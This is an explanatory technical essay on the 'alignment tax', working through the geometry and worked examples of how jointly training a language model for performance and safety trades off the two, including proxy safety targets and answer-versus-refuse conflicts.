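# Training one model for performance and safety: how partly aligned objectives cost performance

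## The problem of training one model for two objectives

Developers of large language models usually train a model both to perform well and to behave safely, for example by refusing dangerous requests or admitting when it is unsure. The same internal numbers have to serve both purposes. Training for one purpose helps the other if both require the same changes to the model. If the changes only partly match, the model performs less well than it would have if trained for performance alone. AI safety researchers count this loss as part of the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up to make an AI system behave as they intend. The size of the loss depends mostly on how far the two purposes agree, but also on the weight given to safety and the amount of training.

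### A medical example

Suppose the developers of a model that answers medical questions score every answer for both accuracy and caution. Many answers do well on both. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* page, which documents a medical benchmark, includes a conversation about insulin for which physicians wrote separate marking criteria. These give 5 points under accuracy for explaining why the patient needs insulin and 7 points under safety for instructions on monitoring. One answer can earn all 12 points, and a model that learns to write such answers improves in both accuracy and safety.

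The accuracy and caution scores favor different responses when the model is unsure. Suppose a patient describes a rash, and the model's best diagnosis has a 60 percent chance of being right. The accuracy score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the caution score is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives its diagnosis, its expected scores are 0.6 for accuracy and −0.4 for caution. If it replies "I don't know", it gets 0 on both, so guessing is better for accuracy but worse for caution.

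To train one model on both scores, the developers have to combine them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this with a single reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the accuracy score plus λ times the caution score, so λ sets how heavily a wrong answer counts against a correct one. At λ = 1, the paper's suggestion for homework help, the guess about the rash has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model should make it. At λ = 100, the suggestion for medical diagnosis, the expected reward is 0.6 − 40 = −39.4. The model should abstain when its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), which is about 99 percent for λ = 100.

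The caution score is only a proxy for safety, since "I don't know" gets full marks for caution even when the patient is describing a heart attack. Accuracy can't stand in for safety either. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark built from real consultations between physicians and specialists, treats whether gains in medical knowledge lead to safe patient management as an open question. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark found a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases across 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools. The medical model Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge. Because these figures come from different tests, they are not evidence that training for accuracy made any model less safe, but they do suggest that a highly accurate model can still give dangerous answers.

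### Objectives as directions

A language model's output is a probability distribution: for each possible answer, the chance that the model will give it. An objective is a score for those answers, averaged over the distribution. In the medical example accuracy is the performance objective and caution is the safety target. The combined score is a weighted sum, performance plus λ times safety, and λ is the safety weight. (The technical literature calls this linear scalarisation.)

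Training raises a score by adjusting a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps. For each weight, a computer can calculate how much a small increase would raise the score. The list of these rates is the gradient. One can picture it as an arrow, in a space with one axis per weight, pointing in the direction that raises the score fastest. Two objectives give two arrows, and the angle between them measures how much the objectives agree. Researchers also draw such arrows in the space of a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text, or in the space of its output probabilities. The angle between the same two objectives can differ between these spaces, so a measured angle means little unless one knows which space the researchers used.

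The output probabilities are the easiest place to see why a correlation is the cosine of an angle. In this example, a patient asks how to adjust an insulin dose, and the model has only four possible answers. The marks below, out of ten, are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy | Caution | Accuracy minus its mean | Caution minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact adjustments, short warning | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
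| General rules, full list of danger signs | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Partly wrong doses, no warning | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| "See your doctor", plus a false claim about insulin | 2 | 4 | −3 | −1 |

Both columns of marks have a mean of 5, and subtracting it leaves the lists (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1). The cosine of the angle between these lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The sum is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 and each length is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = √20, so the cosine is 12/20 = 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. The textbook formula for the correlation ρ is the same calculation, so ρ is also 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the same change is best for both scores, 0 that the scores are unrelated, and −1 that opposite changes are best.

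The two lists also give the directions in which training shifts the probabilities. Suppose the model initially gives each answer with a probability of 25 percent. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so training can raise one only by lowering others. Among small shifts of a given size that keep this total, the one that raises average accuracy most is proportional to (3, 1, −1, −3). Subtracting the mean makes the entries add up to zero. If the starting probabilities were unequal, the likelier answers would count for more in the means and the products, but the rest of the reasoning would stay the same.

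### Budgets and the Pareto frontier

Developers usually set a budget, which is a limit on how far training may move a model from its starting point. They often measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over all answers using the new probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, normally subtracts a penalty proportional to this divergence. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives the budget from that penalty.

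In the insulin example, suppose the developers have a KL divergence budget of about 0.016. If they use it all to train for accuracy, the four probabilities move from 25 percent each to 31, 27, 23 and 19 percent. Average accuracy rises from 5 to 5.40. Caution also rises, to 5.24, even though the developers didn't train for it, because the two directions are partly aligned. If the developers instead train on the weighted sum with λ = 1, the direction is the sum of the two lists, (4, 4, −4, −4). The probabilities of the first two answers rise to about 29.5 percent each, and those of the other two fall to about 20.5 percent each. Accuracy and caution both end at 5.36.

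Training on caution alone would give the reverse of the accuracy run's scores, with accuracy at 5.24 and caution at 5.40. All three outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier for this budget, the set of outcomes in which neither score can rise unless the other falls. Raising λ from zero moves the result along the frontier from the accuracy end towards the caution end. The untrained model, which scores 5 on both, lies inside the frontier. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, calls such points dominated, meaning that some other outcome is better on both scores.

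### Forgone gain and absolute drop

Joint training raised accuracy from 5 to 5.36, but the same amount of optimisation aimed only at accuracy would have raised it to 5.40. The difference of 0.04 is the forgone gain, the extra performance the model would have gained if all the optimisation had gone to performance. Comparing the model before and after training would not reveal it, because accuracy still rose. An absolute drop is a fall in performance below its level before safety training, which can happen in the rash example. A model that guesses on a hundred questions at 60 percent confidence gets about 60 right. If training at λ = 100 then teaches it to abstain on all of them, it gets none right.

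The forgone gain equals the absolute drop plus whatever performance-only training would have added. A before-and-after comparison therefore understates it whenever performance-only training would have improved the model, and misses it entirely when performance goes up. Measuring the forgone gain takes a second training run, from the same starting model and with the same budget, that leaves out the safety target. This requires much more compute than testing a model before and after its safety training, and Young writes that researchers usually measure the tax as the difference between those two benchmark scores. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, likewise write that researchers typically frame the tax as a drop in task accuracy. Their paper also counts a loss of calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its actual success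 rate less well after alignment training.

General definitions tend to use the other baseline. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the tax relative to "an unaligned alternative", meaning a system that somebody could have built instead, not necessarily the same model earlier in training. This matters for reports of a "negative tax", in which safety training improves benchmark scores. The improvement shows that performance on those benchmarks didn't fall, but an unaligned alternative might have scored higher still.

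### The term "alignment tax"

The idea began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an advanced AI takes longer to build if it has to be aligned, because the project needs extra code and testing and cannot always use the fastest methods. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He did not use the word "tax" on the page. In the Alignment Forum copy, he estimates that the aligned project needs at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less, than a project that takes every shortcut but has the same ideas and similar computing resources. He supports this mostly by analogy. For example, NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

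The blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making the term popular. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, cites a talk by Christiano, *Current work in AI alignment*, which it dates to April 3, 2020. According to the Forum, he distinguished between getting the relevant companies and governments to accept the tax and reducing it by making the algorithms that people want to use easier to align.

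*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax on language models. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, put a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant in front of each task, and compared the results with and without it. With the prompt, small models wrote worse Python code but the two largest wrote better code, so the paper refers to "taxes/bonuses". A prompt is a mild intervention, and the researchers warned that more intensive ones might well reduce performance.

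By 2022 "alignment tax" had several meanings, which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separated. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready for use. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same distinctions, under the names performance, cost and date. Training one model on a weighted sum can affect all three, but the conflict between the two directions concerns performance, so from here on "alignment tax" means only the performance tax.

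Leike uses two baselines for his performance tax. His formal definition compares the aligned model with the pretrained model it came from, and counts an absolute drop in any capability as a tax on that capability. His main example is instead a forgone gain. OpenAI, where he then worked, released the image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety restrictions, and he counts this as a performance tax because the model did worse on some uses "than it could have without those mitigations". He also proposes expressing the loss as extra computation. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100 percent.

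*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety-performance trade-offs" because "alignment tax" treats safety and alignment as the same thing and suggests that giving up performance will produce alignment in return. It lists these trade-offs, which it describes as poorly understood, among 18 foundational challenges. The paper notes that the trade-offs for a model that assists a doctor may differ from those for a general assistant that lay people ask about their health. A doctor might catch a wrong guess about a rash, but a patient usually can't, so it might be reasonable to give safety a different weight in each setting, even for the same model. Anwar and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether such trade-offs are fundamental or whether better methods could remove them, and they called for a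 better formalisation. Two years later, Young wrote that the alignment tax still had no mathematical definition, and proposed one based on the angle between the safety direction and the directions of a model's capabilities.

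## How the angle between the objectives sets the cost

In the insulin example, joint training raised accuracy by 0.36 points, which is 90 percent of the 0.40 points that accuracy-only training would have added. The same calculation works for any two objectives, given their correlation ρ and the safety weight λ, under two assumptions. The first is that the scores are linear, meaning that each changes in proportion to how far the model moves in that score's direction. The second is that the budget is round, meaning that the model can move the same distance B in every direction. Both assumptions are reasonable for small changes to a model, because a smooth score is almost linear over a short distance, but they become less accurate as the changes grow.

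### The cost of a weighted sum

Let p be the performance direction and s the safety direction, each scaled to length 1. If training moves the model by a step δ, performance changes by the dot product p·δ (the sum of the products of matching entries), and safety changes by s·δ. Since p and s have length 1, p·s equals ρ, the cosine of the angle between them.

Performance-only training takes the longest allowed step along p. Performance then rises by B, and safety changes by ρB as a side effect. For the weighted sum, the change is p·δ + λ(s·δ), which equals (p + λs)·δ. This is again a linear score, with the direction p + λs, so the best step has length B and points that way. The arrow p + λs has length √(1 + 2λρ + λ²), and the best step is therefore

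δ = B(p + λs) / √(1 + 2λρ + λ²).

Taking the dot product of this step with p and then with s gives the two outcomes:

performance gain = B(1 + λρ) / √(1 + 2λρ + λ²)

safety gain = B(ρ + λ) / √(1 + 2λρ + λ²)

For the insulin example, where ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, the first formula gives 1.6/√3.2, or 89 percent of B. This agrees with the 90 percent above apart from rounding.

The table below lists both gains as percentages of B, which is the most that training could add to either score.

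| Correlation ρ | Angle | Performance and safety at λ = 0 | Performance and safety at λ = 0.25 | Performance and safety at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 100%, 90% | 99.6%, 94% | 97%, 97% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 100%, 50% | 98%, 65% | 87%, 87% |
| 0 | 90° | 100%, 0% | 97%, 24% | 71%, 71% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 100%, −50% | 97%, −28% | 50%, 50% |

The forgone gain, or price of safety, is 100 percent minus the performance figure. At equal weights, the price of safety in the table ranges from 3 percent for closely matched objectives to 50 percent for objectives at 120 degrees. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Kamani, Forsati and colleagues, 2021) defines a "price of fairness" in nearly the same way, as the relative reduction in accuracy compared with the best model that ignores fairness.

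The weight λ applies to the two objectives after their gradients are scaled to length 1, but real scores come in arbitrary units. If the gradient of a safety score is ten times as long as the gradient of the performance score, a training weight of 0.1 has the same effect as λ = 1 in the table. Readers can therefore infer little about the expected loss of performance from a published training weight unless they also know the lengths of the gradients.

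### Why the first steps towards safety are cheap

At λ = 0.25, two unrelated objectives leave the model with 97 percent of the performance gain and 24 percent of the largest possible safety gain. It gives up 3 points of performance for 24 points of safety. To see why, square the performance formula and rearrange it:

(performance gain / B)² = 1 − λ²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + 2λρ + λ²)

When λ is small, the denominator is close to 1, and the performance loss is about λ²(1 − ρ²)/2 as a fraction of B. The safety gain is about λ(1 − ρ²) higher than it would be from training on performance alone. Doubling a small λ therefore doubles the extra safety but quadruples the performance loss. With unrelated objectives, λ = 0.1 reduces performance by 0.5 percent and adds 10 percent of the maximum safety gain, while λ = 0.2 reduces performance by 1.9 percent and adds almost 20 percent.

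Performance-only training brings the model to the point on the edge of its budget that lies furthest in the performance direction. The edge there runs at right angles to that direction, so a small move along it loses almost no performance, just as a step along the shore from the northernmost point of a round island hardly takes you south. Further along, the edge curves away and each step loses more. At the optimum for any weight λ on safety, the next small unit of safety loses λ units of performance. If the loss were smaller, the optimiser could raise the weighted sum by increasing safety, and if it were larger, by reducing safety.

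Because the approximate loss contains ρ², the sign of ρ has little effect on the loss when the weight λ is small. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3 percent for ρ = 0.5 and 0.4 percent for ρ = −0.5. The sign has a much larger effect on the final level of safety.

The first steps toward safety lose little performance when the edge is round, but not every edge is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the space of possible behaviours in small environments when no budget limits training. The space is a many-sided solid, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the best-performing policy sits at a corner, a small safety weight usually has no effect, and a larger one makes the optimum jump to another corner. In the rash example, the best policy jumps from always guessing to always abstaining at λ = 1.5.

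### When a score ends below its starting level

The performance gain is negative only if 1 + λρ is negative. An absolute drop therefore requires a negative correlation and a safety weight above 1/|ρ|. With ρ = −0.5 the weight must exceed 2, and with ρ = −0.1 it must exceed 10. If the correlation is zero or positive, no weight can produce an absolute drop, since even training for safety alone changes performance by ρB, which is then zero or positive.

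The rash example fits this condition once its two scores are on the same scale. Guessing instead of abstaining raises expected accuracy by 0.6 and lowers expected caution by 0.4. With only these two choices, any change that raises one score lowers the other, so ρ = −1 and the condition requires a scaled weight above 1. The caution arrow is 0.4/0.6 as long as the accuracy arrow, so a scaled weight of 1 corresponds to a nominal weight of 1.5, the same threshold as before.

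A real model's performance can also fall in absolute terms for a reason these formulas don't cover. If earlier training has already brought performance to a peak, no direction raises it further, and the drop in performance grows with the square of the distance moved. The section on the amount of optimisation covers this case.

Safety also ends below its starting level whenever λ is smaller than −ρ. In the bottom row of the table, where ρ = −0.5, a weight of 0.25 leaves safety 28 percent of B lower than before training. Performance-only training would have lowered it by 50 percent of B, so the safety term helped, but developers who tested the model before and after training would still find that it had become less safe. At this correlation, both scores rise only if the weight is between 0.5 and 2.

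### Young's frontier

Young describes the same trade-off without using a weight. The theory concerns a model's activations at one layer, and assumes that the model encodes safety and each capability as a direction there. (Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.) A capability plays the part of the performance objective. If α is the angle between the two directions, ΔC the change in capability and ΔS the change in safety, the largest possible safety gain for a given ΔC is

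ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

The proof uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem. We can split the step δ into a part along the capability direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part has length ΔC (negative if capability falls), so the second has length at most √(B² − ΔC²). The safety arrow has components cos α along the capability direction and sin α at right angles to it. The first part of the step therefore adds ΔC cos α to safety. The second adds at most sin α √(B² − ΔC²), which it reaches when it has its maximum length and points along the safety arrow's perpendicular component. The sum of these two contributions is Young's formula. Such a step exists for every ΔC from −B to B, so training can reach the limit exactly, given the assumptions.

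The weighted-sum formulas trace part of this curve. If a step of length B is turned by an angle φ from the capability direction towards the safety direction, it raises capability by B cos φ and safety by B cos(α − φ). Raising λ from zero turns the step from φ = 0 towards φ = α. Turning it past α would move it away from both directions.

So only part of the curve is Pareto-efficient, although Young calls all of it the Pareto frontier. As in the insulin example, the efficient part runs between the best points for each objective, which are ΔC = B for capability and ΔC = B cos α for safety. At 60 degrees, holding capability constant allows a safety gain of 0.87B, while letting capability rise by 0.5B allows a safety gain of B, which is better for both objectives.

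The angle also depends on how one measures the budget. To a first approximation, the KL penalty behind Young's budget weights some directions more heavily than others, but Young simplifies by weighting them all equally. Correcting for this means rescaling the space so that a unit of distance uses the same amount of the budget in every direction, then measuring the angle there. Suppose two objectives point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, and moving along the second axis uses twice as much of the budget per unit of distance as moving along the first. After the correction, they point along (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the cosine between them is 0.6, so objectives that looked unrelated agree fairly well. The formula keeps its form, as Young notes, but the angle that goes into it can change a lot.

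### Setting a weight or setting a minimum

Instead of choosing a point on the frontier by setting λ directly, developers can require a minimum level of safety and train for as much performance as that allows. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how the two approaches connect in language models. Their method steers a model as it generates answers, without changing its weights. It uses a helpfulness score r, a harm score c, a KL penalty and a cap on the average harm score. If some way of answering stays strictly under the cap, developers can solve the capped problem by finding the right λ and maximising r − λc under the same KL penalty. Raising λ never raises the average harm score, so the researchers can find the right value by binary search on a small set of prompts. They describe this value as a "shadow price",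 an economist's term for how much the best achievable score would improve if one loosened the cap slightly.

Whether developers fix λ or a minimum level of safety matters when they don't know the correlation. Suppose they want safety to end no lower than it started. With ρ = 0.5 they give up no performance, because performance-only training already raises safety. With ρ = −0.5 they need λ = 0.5, and the model keeps 87 percent of the performance gain. If they had fixed λ at 0.25 in advance, the model would have kept 97 percent, but safety would have fallen. Fixing λ sets how much performance they will give up for the last unit of safety, but how much safety they get depends on ρ. If they fix a minimum instead, they know safety will reach at least that level, but not how much performance they will give up for the last unit.

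A minimum can be impossible to meet, since no step within the budget raises safety by more than B. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a study of methods for designing physical structures, describes this weakness of minimum levels. Weighted sums have a different weakness. According to *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), every optimum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, but varying the weights might not recover the whole frontier unless the problem is convex. A round budget gives a frontier that bulges outwards, so every point on it is the optimum for some λ, but if a frontier has a dent, no weight gives the points inside it.

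Dents can easily arise when developers choose from a short list of options. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) leave a model's weights unchanged and choose a system prompt for each query, scoring the prompts by w times usefulness plus 1 − w times safety. This is the weighted sum with λ = (1 − w)/w. They found that no single prompt was best at every value of w. A prompt that offers a reasonable compromise might not score highest at any value of w if one rival is much more useful and another is much safer. Developers could select that prompt by setting a minimum safety level instead.

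Evenly spaced weights also tend to produce unevenly spaced results. With unrelated objectives and a round budget, weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 raise safety by 0, 71, 89 and 95 percent of B. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* found that evenly spaced minimum levels generally gave more evenly spaced solutions in its numerical examples.

Enforcing a safety minimum while training a large model is harder in practice than in theory. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual method, which treats λ as a multiplier on the safety constraint, guarantees the minimum only on average, and that developers can't use this guarantee because they can't average a large model's parameters. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the threshold. This also limits only the average harm, so individual answers can still be unsafe.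 Kamani and colleagues warn that constrained training can also stop at a point inside the frontier.

### The sign of the correlation

In the introduction, Young calls the trade-off at α = 0 "linear and unavoidable", which conflicts with the formula. Setting α = 0 gives ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of capability comes with a unit of safety. The best step raises both by B, so there is no trade-off. The unavoidable conflict is at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC.

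The tax rate τ has the same problem. For a single capability it is the square of cos α (a later section deals with many capabilities), and squaring removes the sign. The cosine is 0.5 at 60 degrees and −0.5 at 120 degrees, so τ is 0.25 at both angles. If developers use the whole budget B for safety, safety rises by B at either angle. Capability changes by B cos α, so it rises by 0.5B at 60 degrees and falls by 0.5B at 120 degrees. The tax rate alone therefore can't be used to predict whether capability will rise or fall.

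τ measures how much safety can be gained without changing capability. Setting ΔC = 0 in the formula gives ΔS = B sin α, or B√(1 − τ), which Young calls tax-free safety. This is 0.87B at both angles. At τ = 1 it is zero, because every step towards safety also changes capability. That change could be a gain or a loss, although Young's definition states that any safety gain in this case "requires capability loss".

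The paper partly answers this objection with a corollary on "negative tax". If the planned capability change also points towards safety, the total safety gain is larger than the remaining budget alone would provide. At 60 degrees, for example, a planned capability gain of 0.1B raises the largest possible safety gain from 0.87B to 0.91B. At 120 degrees, the same plan lowers it to 0.81B. The frontier formula therefore distinguishes the two cases, but the tax rate and Young's classification of alignment problems do not. That classification places objectives with α near 0 in an "entangled regime", where a gain in safety supposedly requires a nearly equal loss in capability.

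The entangled regime makes sense if the safety direction points towards danger. This reading fits Young's definition of the direction as measuring the "safety-relevant content" of an activation, and Young's discussion of a dangerous capability that developers can't remove without removing its useful counterpart. On this reading, a model becomes safer by moving against the direction, so a small angle between the direction and a useful capability does mean a severe conflict. However, the theorem counts movement along the direction as a safety gain, so the formula would need a minus sign. Researchers who measure such an angle in a real model have to establish whether the direction points towards safety or danger before they can predict a loss from the angle.

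### A safety target that only partly measures safety

So far s has stood for the score the developers use as their safety target. Young acknowledges that the theory does not address whether that score captures the safety they actually want. Suppose the target has a correlation of 0.7 with real safety, and both the target and the part of real safety it misses are uncorrelated with performance. At λ = 1, performance and the target score each rise by 71 percent of B, as in the table. Real safety rises by only 0.7 times as much, or 50 percent of B. The forgone performance is still 29 percent, because it depends only on the score the developers trained for.

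A perfect target would have given the same real safety at λ = 0.57 and reduced the performance gain by only 13 percent. With the imperfect target, real safety rises by no more than 70 percent of B however high the weight, even if training uses the whole budget on the target and performance doesn't improve at all.

The result is worse if performance conflicts with the part of safety that the target misses. In the worst case that a 0.7 correlation allows, the developers would see both of the scores they track improve, with the target score up by 71 percent of B, but real safety would end about 1 percent of B below its starting level.

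Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a general limit of this kind. They call a measurable score a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true objective, calculated over the behaviour of the starting model. They measure the distance moved by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for small changes is about twice the KL divergence. Its square root plays the part of B. In the insulin example it is 0.18, and multiplying it by 2.24, the standard deviation of the accuracy marks, gives the maximum accuracy gain of 0.40. With both gains in standard deviations, the theorem is

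true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²) / r.

For r = 0.7, √(1 − r²) is 0.714, so the theorem guarantees an improvement in real safety only if the target score rises by more than 71.4 percent of B. Training on the target alone raises the score by 100 percent of B, which guarantees a real gain of at least 41 percent of B. Joint training at λ = 1 with an unrelated performance objective raises it by 70.7 percent of B, which is slightly below the threshold, so the theorem guarantees no real gain. Using part of the budget for performance therefore lowers the target score and also weakens the guarantee that a flawed target gives about real safety.

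The correlation can also break down during training, since it describes only the starting model's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the true objective was the patient's health and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The starting policy scored −72.6 on health (in thousands; higher is better). Training on the proxy lowered the score to −599 when the policy could move any distance from its starting point, but raised it to −47.6 with the best χ² penalty on that distance. In their language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy for a larger one. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with one.

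Karwowski and colleagues explain such reversals geometrically. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees and training starts in the interior of the space of possible behaviours, training at first improves both. When it reaches the edge of that space, it has to follow the edge, which may lower the true score. In their experiments on small simulated environments, the true score rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases.

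They also derived a rule for stopping training in time, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. A correlation of 0.7, for example, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. With that limit, training should stop once the proxy rises per unit of distance at less than 71 percent of the fastest possible rate. The rule prevented every reversal in their tests but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because it must be safe for every objective within the permitted angle, it often stops training that would still have improved the true one.

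## Two sources of conflict: incompatible answers and limited capacity

The cost formulas take the correlation between performance and safety as given and don't explain why the two objectives diverge. The objectives may require different outputs for the same input, so no model can satisfy both. Or the desired outputs may be compatible, but the model has too few internal units to produce them all accurately. A larger model can remove only the second kind of conflict.

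### Two desired outputs for one input

Suppose a model reads messages from patients and gives each message a single urgency score. The performance target y₁ is how soon the patient needs care, and the safety target y₂ is how much harm a delay could do. The developers shift and scale both targets to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the message determines both targets, so a flexible enough model could predict either one perfectly.

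If f is the model's score for a message, training minimises the average of (f − y₁)² + λ(f − y₂)². Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best score for each message:

f = (y₁ + λy₂) / (1 + λ).

A message with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2 therefore gets a score of 1.5 at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 0.25. The score differs from the performance target by λ(y₂ − y₁)/(1 + λ). Because both targets have a variance of 1, the average of (y₂ − y₁)² is 2(1 − ρ), and the average squared error on performance is

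(λ/(1 + λ))² · 2(1 − ρ).

Training for performance alone would have reduced this error to zero, so the safety target causes all of it. For comparison, a model that gives every message a score of 0 has an error of 1. With ρ = 0.6, the performance error is 0.2 at λ = 1 but only 0.032 at λ = 0.25. The smaller weight still reduces the error on the safety target from 0.8 to 0.51, so here too the first improvements in safety add little to the performance error.

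The sign of the correlation matters more here than it did for small weights under a round budget. The performance error is three times as large for ρ = −0.5 as for ρ = 0.5. This example has no budget, so training continues until the model reaches the compromise. The further apart the two targets are, the further the compromise is from the performance target. If ρ = −1 and λ = 1, the targets cancel out and the model gives every message a score of 0, which is no better than ignoring the messages.

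The angle between the objectives also changes during training. If the model starts by giving every message a score of 0, the changes that reduce the two errors fastest are proportional to y₁ and y₂, and the cosine between them is ρ. At the compromise, any change that reduces one error increases the other, so the cosine is −1 whatever its initial value. Researchers who measure the angle late in training can therefore find complete opposition between objectives that were closely aligned at the start.

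### Answering or refusing the same prompt

A language model can only divide its probability between an answer and a refusal, because it can't average them as it can two numbers. Developers commonly train it with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired response. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

Suppose the performance data contain a prompt with an answer, and the safety data contain the same prompt with a refusal. If the model answers with probability p and refuses otherwise, training minimises −ln p − λ ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.25, the model answers 80 percent of the time. Its performance loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, while a model trained only to answer would have a loss of zero.

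For a weight λ, the performance loss is ln(1 + λ), which is close to λ when λ is small. Doubling a small weight therefore roughly doubles the loss, whereas it quadruples the loss in the urgency example. The two examples differ because moving an urgency score slightly away from its target adds almost no squared error, while every percentage point of probability that moves from the answer to the refusal adds at least 0.01 nats.

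The compromise may also be one nobody wants. An urgency score of 1.2 is a little more cautious than a score of 1, but the language model gives a full answer to four in five users who send the same prompt and refuses the rest. If the developers make the model always choose its more likely response, it answers everyone when λ is below 1 and refuses everyone when λ is above 1.

### A bound on the loss

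Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse this kind of conflict across whole datasets. They consider a developer who fine-tunes an already aligned model for a new task, such as coding, and wants to keep it safe. The developer may not have the original safety data, so training uses a substitute dataset and minimises

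task loss + λ × loss on the substitute safety data,

where both are log losses. The capability gap is the difference between the trained model's task loss and the lowest possible task loss. Chen and colleagues prove that

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ q(x) · KL(safety outputs for x ‖ task outputs for x).

The sum covers only inputs x that appear in both datasets, and q(x) is the share of the safety data with input x. The KL divergence measures how far the target outputs in the safety data are from those in the task data.

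The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's outputs on all task inputs and the safety outputs on all other inputs. The trained model minimises the weighted sum, so the ideal model's sum can't be lower. Since the ideal model has no capability gap, the trained model's gap is at most λ times the ideal model's excess loss on the safety data. The ideal model has this excess loss only on the shared inputs, where it gives the task's outputs, and the excess on each of these inputs equals the KL divergence in the formula.

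In the answer-or-refuse example, the bound is infinite because refusals have zero probability in the task data, and the KL divergence divides by that probability. The actual gap is 0.22 nats. Even a finite bound can be loose. If the task data contained refusals for 1 percent of the copies of the prompt, the bound at λ = 0.25 would be 1.15 nats, while the actual gap would be 0.19 nats.

The calculation that gave the 80 percent also puts a finite limit on the capability gap. Suppose an input makes up a share d of the task data and a share q of the safety data. The best model mixes the two desired outputs in the ratio d to λq, so each response keeps at least d/(d + λq) of the probability that the task data give it. This raises the task loss on that input by at most ln(1 + λq/d), which adds at most λq to the average task loss. Summed over all shared inputs, the capability gap is at most λ times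 the share of the safety data whose inputs also appear in the task data. If 2 percent of the safety prompts are shared and λ = 1, the gap is at most 0.02 nats, however much the desired outputs differ.

### Why separate inputs can remove the conflict

If the datasets share no inputs, both limits are zero, because a sufficiently flexible model can learn the task's outputs for the task inputs and the safety outputs for the safety inputs. In the earlier finding, unrelated objectives reduced the performance gain by 29 percent at equal weights because the budget was limited. Without a budget, training can continue until the model meets both targets.

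Developers can sometimes help a model tell identical requests apart by adding information. A nurse and a patient in a mental health crisis might both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous. If the model sees only the question, it has to treat both people alike. If the prompt also states when a question comes from a hospital's staff system, the model can answer the nurse in full and respond more carefully to the patient. This works only if the added information is reliable.

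Real models don't learn each prompt separately, because their usefulness depends on applying what they learn to new prompts. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may therefore also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the model family can produce the desired outputs, and its proof needs a single model that produces all of them.

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. They first trained it on Orca, a set of instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets with the weight λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A larger weight kept the model closer to its original training but left a larger capability gap. The gap was smallest for Commitpackft, a dataset of code changes, and larger for Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions similar to Orca's.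 The researchers attribute this to the code prompts overlapping less with Orca.

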